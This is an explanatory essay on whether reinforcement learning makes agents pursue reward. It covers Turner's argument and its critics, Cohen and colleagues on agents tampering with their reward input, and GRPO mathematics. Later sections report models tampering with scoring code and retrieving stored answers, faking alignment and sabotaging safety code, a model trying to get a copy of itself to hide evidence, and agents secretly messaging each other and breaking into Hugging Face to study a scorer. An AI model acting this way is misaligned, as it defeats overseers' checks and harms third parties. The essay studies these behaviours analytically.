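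A note that Turner added in September 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO and the older REINFORCE. Model-free methods train a policy without a model that predicts the results of actions. In the original text, Turner thought the main lessons would carry over to other methods, although the choice of method might strongly affect which values an agent acquires. Much of the dispute is about this wider claim.

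### What reward does during training

REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, changes the weights after each action by

α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

where α is the step size and G is the return that followed the action. A return of 10 changes the weights ten times as much as a return of 1, and a negative return makes the action less likely. Reward therefore sets the size and direction of an update. Turner suggests replacing the word with "cognition-updater", because "reward" sounds like something the agent must enjoy.

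In Turner's main example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led the AI to do this, such as recognizing trash and grabbing it. Later the AI works out that the button causes these updates. Turner sees no reason why it would then seize the button. Pressing the button would make the AI more likely to press it again, but its training has never strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of such updates.

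The update rule alone doesn't determine whether an agent will come to optimize reward. If the AI had put the trash away because it predicted a reward, the same update would have strengthened that way of deciding, and Turner agrees that this could lead to reward optimization. His conclusion therefore also depends on the claim that agents rarely think about reward early in training. He compares reward with the colour of the room. An AI that trains in a blue room could in principle learn to act for the sake of blue walls, but nobody takes that possibility seriously. The comparison is imperfect, because training in rooms of other colours would break the link between blue walls and reward, whereas the goal of getting reward would still match what is rewarded in every room.

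Turner also considers an AI that presses the button by accident while exploring. He accepts the premise that this would make it more likely to press the button again, and he advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can foresee the effects of pressing it.

### The far-off drug

The convergence theorems seem to contradict this account, since an agent with an optimal policy must go wherever reward is greatest. Turner replies that if reward were guaranteed to become an agent's target, the learning algorithm could turn anyone into a drug addict. If a drug on the other side of the world gave an enormous reward, value iteration would pass the drug's value back to the neighbouring states, then to their neighbours, until it reached a person's home.

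For example, suppose staying at home earns 1 per step, so staying forever is worth 100 at γ = 0.99. The drug is 50 moves away. The first 49 moves earn nothing, and the last earns 1,000 and ends the run. After 50 sweeps of value iteration, the table entry for setting out from home is 0.99⁴⁹ × 1,000, or about 611. This is more than 100, so the optimal policy is to go.

Turner also argues that real agents do not try everything. An AI that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself, and for the same reason a sensible agent will not explore taking control of its own reward. He concludes that the theorems do not apply to such agents, "even in spirit".

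Value iteration is an odd choice of example, because it works from a full description of the task and can calculate the value of heading for the drug without the agent ever travelling or taking it. Exploration matters for methods that learn by trial and error, such as Q-learning. Suppose an epsilon-greedy program has four moves, picks one at random a tenth of the time, and otherwise heads home. The chance that it sets out and makes the 50 moves straight to the drug is 0.025⁵⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁰. Watkins and Dayan's theorem still applies, because this probability isn't zero, but no actual run would be long enough. Turner's objection is therefore strong for agents that learn by trial and error, but it doesn't apply to an agent that already knows where the reward is and plans accordingly.

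For policy gradients, the essay's stated subject, the corresponding theorem is Agarwal and colleagues' result for softmax tables. Under this theorem, each state, including the one next to the drug, must be the starting point of some training runs. A simulator can provide these starts and can restart an agent after a fatal action. Atari agents, for example, lose many games in training with little harm. The remark about deadly actions therefore applies to agents that learn in the real world, and much less to those that learn in a simulator first.

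Turner has since added in discussion that an agent able to interfere with its own training could set the step size to zero. The step sizes would then have a finite sum, which is another reason the tabular convergence theorem would not apply.

### When the conditions of a theorem fail

A theorem's conclusion may still be true when its conditions do not hold. Greedy learning, for example, has no guarantee of convergence, but it produced the best backgammon program of its time. So the failure of the convergence theorems removes a reason to expect reward optimizers but gives no reason to expect something else. Turner's case for expecting something else has to rest on the update rule and on his claim about what agents think early in training.

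A theorem can also be a useful guide when its conditions hold only approximately, as long as its conclusion degrades gradually. In policy iteration, the bound on the loss is proportional to the largest error in the values, so a small enough error does little harm. Violating other conditions can do much more harm. In the first two-state task, the greedy program never tried "go", and more accurate values for staying would not have helped. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's problem with equal updates, the weight shrinks to the correct value at γ = 0.83 and grows without limit at γ = 0.84.

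The harm from finite exploration depends on where the reward is. If the twenty-point switch is in the bottom left corner of the five-by-five grid from the beginning of training, and the program's first walks are random, more than half of them reach the switch before the goal, because the switch is much nearer to the start. Q-learning will soon prefer the switch, as the theorem leads us to expect, although no entry has been updated infinitely many times. But the theorem cannot predict whether a program will find the drug 50 moves away. "Even in spirit" is therefore too strong in general, but about right for rewards that exploration does not reach.

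A reader of Turner's work raised a more practical objection. Suppose an engineer puts the reward in place A, and the trained agent goes there although no theorem guarantees it. The reader asked why it is misleading to say that the agent is maximizing reward. Turner answered that this can be misleading, and that the engineer has observed a network whose policy reliably reaches A.

Both descriptions fit the observation. The reader's is correct in the weakest of the three senses, that the policy earns a high return. It becomes misleading if the engineer then predicts that the agent will follow the reward when the reward moves to B. The CoinRun agent failed to follow the coin in this way. Engineers can keep using a method because its agents score well in tests, whether or not a theorem explains the scores. This weakens the reader's other argument, that nobody would use these methods if the theorems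 did not work reasonably well in practice.

### Does selecting for reward produce agents that want it?

Another argument that training produces reward optimizers does not rely on a convergence theorem. Training keeps whatever earns reward, so it might be expected to end with agents that want reward. Turner first replies that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that people optimize inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly their success in passing on their genes, including through relatives. Evolution selected for that fitness but produced people who care about many other things, so selecting for something does not in general produce agents that optimize it.

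His second reply is that selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes along with reward. Suppose an agent gets a reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects.

This second reply is correct as long as the correlation is perfect. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that a perfect correlation is an extremely strong condition. He argued that once an agent understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to do better than trying to complete the task, and gradient descent will select for that strategy over time. He also thought that people's failure to pursue reward single-mindedly was weak evidence, because the human brain does much more than search for a policy with high reward.

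Lukas Finnveden distinguished two situations. In the first, the behavior that earns the most reward differs from doing the task well only if the AI can seize control of the reward, and he found Turner's view plausible there. In the second, the two always differ slightly. For example, when people rate an AI's answers, the AI can almost always earn slightly more reward by working out which answer they will rate highest.

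The softmax task with two actions gives a rough idea of how fast such selection would be. Suppose one action stands for completing the task and the other for seeking reward. Both strategies earn a reward of 1 in 99 situations out of 100, but only reward-seeking earns it in the remaining one, so the gap in average reward is 0.01. If the agent initially seeks reward with a probability of one in a million, exact gradient ascent with a step size of 1 takes about 50 million steps to make the two strategies equally likely. If the initial probability is one in a hundred, it takes about 5,400. A network is more complex than a table with two entries, but the example shows how both sides could be partly right, because training may favour reward-seeking at every step and still end long before that strategy becomes common.

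Steve Byrnes gave other reasons why a small advantage in reward might not decide the outcome. Regularization, which makes training favour some solutions over others that fit about as well, could lead to a policy that earns slightly less reward. An agent that already likes completing the task, and understands its situation, might also avoid experiences that would change what it likes. Byrnes would have weakened the essay's claim to say that an agent "won't necessarily" try to maximize reward, which is much easier to defend.

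Turner similarly argues that an agent will try to preserve its values. An AI that wants the trash put away would foresee that pressing the button would change what it wants, and that less trash would be put away as a result, so it would not press the button. The commenter jacob_cannell objected that an agent able to predict how updates will change it should also be able to predict reward, and would pursue the reward unless something else weighed against it. Turner answered that people noticed how vices reinforce themselves long before they knew about reward circuits in the brain. That seems right about people, but it shows only that an agent can resist a reward it foresees, and Turner's argument presupposes an agent that already cares about something other than reward.

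Researchers add another layer of selection by keeping the methods and settings that raise the return. Critics of the essay point out that this is a deliberate effort to build systems that maximize reward. Turner doubts this selection is strong enough to produce agents that care about reward. For instance, picking the best of 12 training runs can make a rare kind of agent at most 12 times as likely. If one run in 10,000 produced a reward optimizer, the chosen agent would have at most a 0.12% chance of being one.

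Over many years and millions of runs, selection could be far stronger than that. But selecting agents by return favours a reward optimizer only if it outscores agents that do the task. If it outscored them by openly abandoning the task, most researchers would call that a bug and change the reward. Researchers' choices are therefore a good reason to expect high-return policies, but a much weaker reason to expect reward optimizers.

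### Agents that plan

Some programs predict where each course of action leads and take the one with the highest predicted reward. "Reward optimizer" may describe how the code of such a program works. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and maximizes expected reward, but he doubts that real training produces anything close to it.

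Planning changes the argument about exploration, as the grid shows. Suppose a planner has a full description of the grid, and the description is updated when the switch is installed. From the starting corner, the switch is four moves away, and going there has a return of 16.4, compared with 2.53 for the goal. A planner that looks four moves ahead goes to the switch at once, without having tried it or trained further.

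If nobody updates the description, the planner predicts the usual −1 for entering that cell and walks to the goal. It maximizes predicted reward, so what it pursues in a new situation depends on its model's predictions there. Planners that learn their reward model from experience can therefore generalize wrongly too.

Many planners combine search with learned estimates. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, searches several moves ahead and uses a network to estimate the value of the positions it reaches. Turner doesn't think this makes the whole system a reward optimizer, because the network may have learned to value something that merely correlated with winning. Critics reply that a deeper search corrects such errors wherever it reaches the end of the game. Unlimited search would indeed correct them all, but actual moves come from limited searches, and the effect of the network's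 errors depends on how much the search, rather than the network, determines the move. Turner suspects that this is the key factor.

Restricting the essay to model-free training doesn't exclude planning either, because a model-free method can train a network that plans. Critics raise the related possibility that a network with memory can respond to changes in reward without further training. Suppose one of two levers pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, with a 1% chance before each pull that they swap. A network without memory that has learned to pull the left lever keeps pulling it after a swap, until further training changes its weights. A network that remembers its past rewards can do better. After a long run of payouts, three failures in a row make it slightly more likely than not that the levers have swapped, so the best policy is to change levers at that point. Policy gradient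 training can produce a network that follows such a rule even with its weights frozen.

This network responds to reward, which the CoinRun agent could not do, but it might use reward only as evidence about the levers. To find out whether it optimizes for reward itself, an engineer would have to offer it a choice where the two possibilities predict different actions, such as a button that feeds a 1 into the reward input without any payout.

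In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found planning in a model-free agent for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They searched the network's internal activity for concepts useful for planning, studied how plans formed there, and changed the agent's behaviour by intervening on those plans. The planning strongly resembled a parallel search forwards and backwards. It emerged during training together with the ability to benefit from extra computation before acting.

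So an agent trained without a model of its environment can learn to plan, but this does not show that it plans to get reward. It could plan to get boxes onto target squares without representing reward, and in ordinary Sokoban the same moves achieve both goals.

### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne on advanced agents

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue for nearly the opposite of Turner's conclusion. They argue that an idealized agent that must learn its goal from its observations would have an incentive to take control of its own reward.

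Cohen explains the setup in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. In his thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent has to learn which actions raise the reward. The reward might depend on the number on the box or on the number that reaches the computer, and the agent's experience fits at least these two hypotheses because the numbers are the same as long as the equipment works.

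Now suppose the agent can hold a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Working honestly keeps the box at 0.8, and holding up the card lets it drop to 0.6 for that step. If the reward depends on the box, the agent loses 0.2 by trying the card once. If the reward depends on what reaches the computer, the agent gains 0.2 at this step and every later one, a discounted total of 20 at γ = 0.99. Trying the card is therefore worthwhile if the agent gives the second hypothesis a probability of more than about 1%. When it tries the card, it receives a reward of 1, because the reward is whatever comes through the camera. Cohen and colleagues point out that, in general, no observation can refute the hypothesis that the sending of the reward is what counts.

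An agent that cares only about the next reward would try the card only if it thought the second hypothesis more likely than not. Cohen and colleagues discuss several remedies, including this kind of short-sightedness, imitation learning and risk aversion, and have concerns about all of them.

Turner's point about exploration does little to answer this argument. The agent doesn't need to discover the card during training, because it can think of the card, assign a modest probability to its working, and calculate that a trial is worthwhile. A strong enough inductive bias towards the first hypothesis would prevent the trial by keeping the probability of the second too low to make it worthwhile.

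Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that plans in an unknown environment towards a goal it has learned, and their conclusion depends on a few assumptions. In the interview, Cohen defines a reinforcement learning agent as a program that learns how its actions lead to reward and then selects actions to maximize it. Towards AI's summary of the paper, *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, adds that an "advanced" agent can find the best policies and carry them out. Cohen and colleagues therefore assume something close to optimal behaviour as part of the agent's description, whereas Watkins and Dayan derived optimal behaviour by proving convergence under conditions on the table, the data and the step sizes.

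The argument therefore shows what a capable planner would do if it chose its actions by expected reward. It does not show that training a network with PPO produces such a planner, which is what Turner disputes, so both sides could be right. But if engineers build such planners directly, Turner's doubts about policy gradients no longer apply, and the argument of Cohen and colleagues becomes a serious reason for concern. The University of Oxford's *Future AI Could Present a Serious Danger to Humans* reports their most alarming conclusion, that under certain assumptions a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy. In the same article, Cohen asks whether researchers could design advanced agents that avoid those assumptions.

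### What Turner changed in 2025

The 2022 essay argued that for reward to become an agent's main aim, the agent would probably have to start pursuing reward early in training, when it knows nothing about reward. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), Turner withdraws this argument for language models. These models are pretrained on huge amounts of text, so they already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward may be present from the first update, and training can strengthen them. In the 2022 essay, Turner had acknowledged not yet having analysed the effect of pretraining.

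In the two-strategy example, this means a higher starting probability. Raising it from one in a million to one in a hundred cut the wait from 50 million steps to about 5,400. Nobody has measured the corresponding probabilities for a language model, but the example shows why changing them at the start could matter so much.

Turner gives two more reasons why he now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022. Models may learn the stereotype that clever AIs always seek reward from their training text, and then act it out. Giving a language model a chosen priority also seems easier than he had thought, and that priority could be reward. He still predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimizer, and he maintains that reward is not by definition an agent's goal.

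He has said what would prove the prediction wrong. After standard training, with no instructions to maximize reward or demonstrations of doing so, a system would have to be tested on varied tasks and, more than 70% of the time, choose a higher reward signal over completing the task. It would also have to try to influence the signal itself, for instance by tampering with the reward function.

The last requirement is stricter than Turner's 2022 definition, which he repeats in the later essay. An agent that always went for the switch in the grid would be choosing reward over the task, but it would leave the reward signal alone. The same is true of a program that writes the expected test answers into its code instead of solving the problem. Turner calls this specification gaming, which means earning reward in a way the designer did not intend. A system that did this reliably would arguably be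 a reward optimizer by the 2022 definition, but it would not count against his prediction.

Readers of the 2025 essay disagreed about how much the distinction matters. One saw little practical difference, since a deployed system might have no reward signal to overwrite. Another replied that the distinction changes where effort should go, because if a model does pursue the signal, securing the reward function becomes more important and there is less need to worry that training has given the model some other goal.

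## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model begins reinforcement learning with weights from pretraining, whereas the CoinRun agents began with random weights. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in huge amounts of text. The resulting model, usually called the base model, can already write plausible solutions to many mathematics problems.

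Developers then train the model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or coding problems with automatic tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In the corresponding MDP, the state is the problem plus the text written so far, and each action adds one token. The only reward comes at the end, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

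### Comparing answers within a group

Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes it as a variant of PPO designed to use less memory and train more stably. Each GRPO update has four steps.

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often 8 or 16, choosing tokens with some randomness.
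2. The checker gives each answer i a reward rᵢ.
3. The program calculates an advantage Aᵢ for each answer by comparing it with the rest of the group.
4. The program makes every token more likely in answers with a positive advantage, and less likely in answers with a negative one.

The advantage in the third step is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

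The fourth step uses PPO's clipping. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The program adjusts the weights to raise the average, over all tokens, of

min[ρAᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ]

where "clip" keeps ρ within the two limits and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Some versions also penalise the model for moving far from the base model.

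If one answer in 16 is correct, it has an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.26. If 12 are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.73. A rare success therefore changes the weights much more than a common one. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

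GRPO replaces PPO's value estimates with the average reward of a group of answers, so it has no learned value estimates that could diverge. It doesn't bootstrap, because it uses the reward for a finished answer. Training is also close to on-policy, because the answers come from the current model or a very recent version of it. Function approximation is therefore the only part of the deadly triad that is clearly still present.

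### One success in a million tries

GRPO is much worse at meeting the condition that a program must keep trying everything. If the model solves a problem once in a million tries, about one in 62,500 groups of 16 answers contains a correct one, and the model learns nothing from the other groups for that problem.

| Chance of success per try | Groups of 16 with both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|
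| 50% | Nearly all |
| 10% | 81% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| One in a million | 0.0016% |

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 1,000 tokens. The model gives each one a probability above zero, so unlimited sampling would eventually produce them all, but a training run can try only a vanishing fraction. Pretraining determines which answers are likely to be tried, and a good answer that starts with a tiny probability may never be sampled. A tiny starting probability for a good action also caused the long plateaus of the softmax policy gradient, but in that case the algorithm had the exact gradient.

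Unlike the entries of a table, a language model's weights are shared across problems, so training on easier problems can improve its chances on a hard one that it has never solved. If the chance rose from one in a million to one in a thousand, about one group in 63 would contain a success, and training on the hard problem itself could begin.

### What training adds to the base model

The optimum in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is known, unlike the best possible score in Tetris. An optimal policy solves every problem at every attempt, so its expected reward is 1.

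In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tracked a model as it trained on 2,000 mathematics problems. Its success rate on those problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%. The policy was therefore far from optimal even on its training tasks, although a network with billions of weights could presumably have memorised 2,000 answers. The model made eight attempts at each problem per training pass, so a problem that it solves once in a million tries would need about 125,000 passes to produce one success on average.

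They also wanted to know whether training had made any new problems solvable. For this they used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. If the model solves a given problem with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The ranking of two models can depend on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 2%, while the trained model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. At k = 1, the base model averages 11% and the trained model 45%. At k = 256, the base model averages 99.7% and the trained model 50%.

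Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal across mathematics, coding and visual problems. The trained models did better with a single try, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries, k, grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart at k = 128. The trained models also tended to produce solutions that the base model was already likely to write, and on one competition the problems the trained model solved were nearly a subset of those the base model solved.

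With each of six training algorithms, the trained model's success rate with one try was 42.6 to 43.9 percentage points below the base model's pass@256 on new problems of the same kind. Using groups of 32 answers instead of 8 helped slightly. Making the trained model's output as random as the base model's also helped slightly, so a loss of variety explains only part of why the trained model could solve a narrower range of problems. By contrast, training a model on solutions written by a stronger model did extend that range.

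Pass@k can reward lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct. By this measure, training improved results at every k.

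Yue and colleagues anticipated the problem and read solutions by hand. Among the hardest grade-school problems that each model could solve, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25, and the trained model for 23 out of 25. These samples are too small to settle the matter for mathematics. The objection is much weaker for code, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The base models overtook the trained ones on code as well. In the coding and visual comparisons, though, the starting models had already learned to follow instructions, because reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained model is often unstable on such tasks.

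A more basic limitation is that these results describe particular training runs on models of moderate size. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would let a model solve problems that its base model cannot. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts their account of standard training, in which problems the model never answers correctly give it nothing to reinforce. It argues that the model needs some outside structure before it can learn from reward on such problems. A curriculum is meant to supply that structure by ordering the training problems so that earlier ones prepare the model for later ones, extending the range of problems it can learn to solve. If this works, it is because training on earlier problems changes weights that the model also uses on later ones, which raises the chance of a first correct answer.

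So the base model's range is better understood as a limit on what ordinary sampling finds than on what reinforcement learning can ever teach. *Thinking Sparks!* cites evidence from Morris and colleagues that such training mostly activates or rearranges abilities the base model already has.

### Better scores from random rewards

In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable rewards, the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points. With correct rewards it rose by 29.1 points.

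If rewards don't depend on the answers, every policy has the same expected return, so every policy is optimal. The model therefore can't have improved by finding a policy with a higher return. In GRPO, each answer's expected advantage is also zero under random rewards. Something other than information about correctness must have produced the gain.

*Checking the Checkers* sets out three competing explanations. According to Shao's team, clipping pushes the model towards what it already tends to write. With ε at 0.2, clipping stops a token with a probability of 0.9 from falling past 0.72, but its upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach. A token with a probability of 0.05 is stopped at 0.04 on the way down and 0.06 on the way up. Random updates can therefore make common tokens more common. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of code, which works well for it on these problems.

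The second explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's pretraining data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the Qwen2.5-Math technical report acknowledges possible contamination from similar problems in the MATH training and validation sets.

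The third explanation is that the gains come from the strength of the starting model. Its supporters argue that the bias from clipping is too small for a model to learn from, and they report gains in models outside the Qwen family. In Shao's experiments, however, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. The studies used different models, prompts and clipping, so their results are hard to compare. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the answers are, and warns that less variety can also leave a model with a poor solution.

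*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested how much the effect of training depends on the starting point. Two versions of a model trained on identical answers with identical random rewards changed by different amounts. In another experiment, models were trained for 500 steps with random rewards on "problems" made of random tokens. One group saw only the tokens, and the other saw them after an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The two groups then differed sharply in accuracy. The instruction evidently prompted useful behaviour that some of the random updates reinforced.

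A rising test score during reinforcement learning is weak evidence that the model learned from the reward. A researcher can check by training a second copy with random rewards and measuring how much of the gain remains.

Chance can also affect the scores. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to generate answers. The standard deviation of a model's score was between 5 and 15 percentage points. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds over three points. A model that solves each problem 30% of the time would have a standard deviation of 8.4 points on this test from sampling alone.

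These seeds affect the testing of a finished model, whereas the spread among simulated robots came from separate training runs. Averaging 20 tests would cut the 8.4 points to 1.9 but would not show the result of a second training run. The same calculation gives only about two points of noise for the 500 problems of MATH-500, so the 21.4-point gain from random rewards is much too large to be testing noise.

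### Cheating when no reward is paid

The limit on exploration also applies to cheating, because training can reinforce a way of fooling the checker only after the model has tried it. A more capable model has more ways to cheat as well as more ways to do the task. *Checking the Checkers* reports that models too weak to produce such a trick could not learn to exploit it, and that Llama-3.1-8B resisted cheating even after researchers had primed it, while Qwen models of similar size did not.

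*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI testing organisation METR, describes many cases in which leading models tampered with scoring code or obtained a stored answer instead of solving the problem. OpenAI's o3 did so in at least 0.7% of runs on a large collection of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, and o3 eventually cheated in every run of one of them. METR suggests o3 may have cheated more on these tasks because it could read the entire scoring function, but the tasks were also harder and used different software around the model.

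Misunderstanding the user's intention explains at most part of this cheating. When METR asked o3 whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. In another task, telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task as intended, had almost no effect. It still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt described the work as helping scientists with real research, though METR concedes that o3 could probably tell that this scenario was artificial. On some other tasks, o3 consistently said that its cheating was what the user wanted.

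The model receives no reward during METR's tests, and its weights do not change. METR therefore treats the cheating as evidence that the model learned to cheat for reward in training and now does so on similar tasks. This is plausible, but METR did not observe the training, and a model may also pick up ideas about cheating from its pretraining text.

### The task, the score and the reward

We can distinguish between the task the user wants done, the score a program assigns, and the reward used to update the model's weights. In RLVR, the score is usually also the reward. METR's tests have a score but no reward, so a model that tampers with the scoring there is acting to raise its score rather than to do the task.

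At least three kinds of model would change tests when a problem is hard. One has learned the habit of doing so, another aims at a high score, and a third aims at reward and believes that reward comes from the score. To tell the last two apart, a researcher could convince the model that the score will never affect its training. A model that aims at reward should then stop trying to raise the score, while one that aims at the score should continue. The researcher could also test the model by giving it a way to raise its reward while lowering its visible score.

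METR did neither, but one of its observations suggests a learned habit. In many runs of one task, o3 wrote code to read answers that it wrongly assumed were stored where it could access them. This could not raise its score. A learned habit would explain the behavior, but so would an attempt to raise the score based on a mistaken belief about the files.

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* showed that the same kind of cheating can affect a model differently depending on what the training instructions say about it. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on some of the company's own coding tasks and then trained it on those tasks. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave elsewhere, for example by faking agreement with its developers' aims and sabotaging code for safety research. When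 the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

Both versions rewarded cheating, so the rewards alone don't determine what a model learns to pursue. The experiment also shows that learning to cheat can change a model's behaviour when there is no score to raise, which one would not predict from an aim of maximizing reward alone. Because the researchers supplied the tricks, the experiment can't show how often a model would find them on its own.

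### When cheating spoils the measurement

An agent's return is hard to measure when the agent interferes with the measurement. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depends on how METR counts the cheating.

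| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The first line uses METR's standard method, but METR considers none of the three figures robust. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate the model's ability. Leaving these runs out removes all the data for several long tasks. METR concluded from other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

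The model's policy has a high return if the scoring program's output counts as the return, but a considerably lower one if only honest solutions count. METR also cautions that the rate of cheating depends partly on the prompts and the wording of the tasks, so it is not a fixed property of the model.

Tests of the model's goals face a similar difficulty, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so visible, and would worry more if future models showed much less of it, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

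### The agents that wanted to understand the scorer

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but most of the activity came from an unreleased model. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they could pass only by cheating.

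Wijk and colleagues had an AI system read the reasoning of 100 agents and classify their stated reasons for joining. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer. For about 60%, the main motive was to understand the scorer or get its source code, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or the records of other agents' attempts. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, and they note that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

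Within hours, the agents had found a general way to produce answers that would have passed. But they spent days trying to satisfy the scorer because they believed it would also examine how they had obtained the answers, which OpenAI's version of the test did not do.

This is stronger evidence of planning around a score than anything in CoinRun, where the network received no information about reward. These agents acted on beliefs about how their work would be judged. But this doesn't show that they valued reward for its own sake. An agent that wanted only to finish its task, and equated finishing with getting a passing score, would have had the same reasons to study the scorer.

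Some of the agents' behaviour is hard to explain if each was trying to maximize its own reward. Several risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the others. An agent with an impossible task may have had little to lose, and one such agent reasoned that its utility might already be near zero. The classifier also listed helping peers or the group among the motives of 21 of the 100 agents.

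Training could have produced this helpfulness without making any agent care about reward. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose, but they cite a presentation in which OpenAI said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. GRPO and similar methods reinforce everything an agent writes in a successful run. If agents that shared information also passed their tasks more often, training would have reinforced the sharing along with whatever earned the reward.
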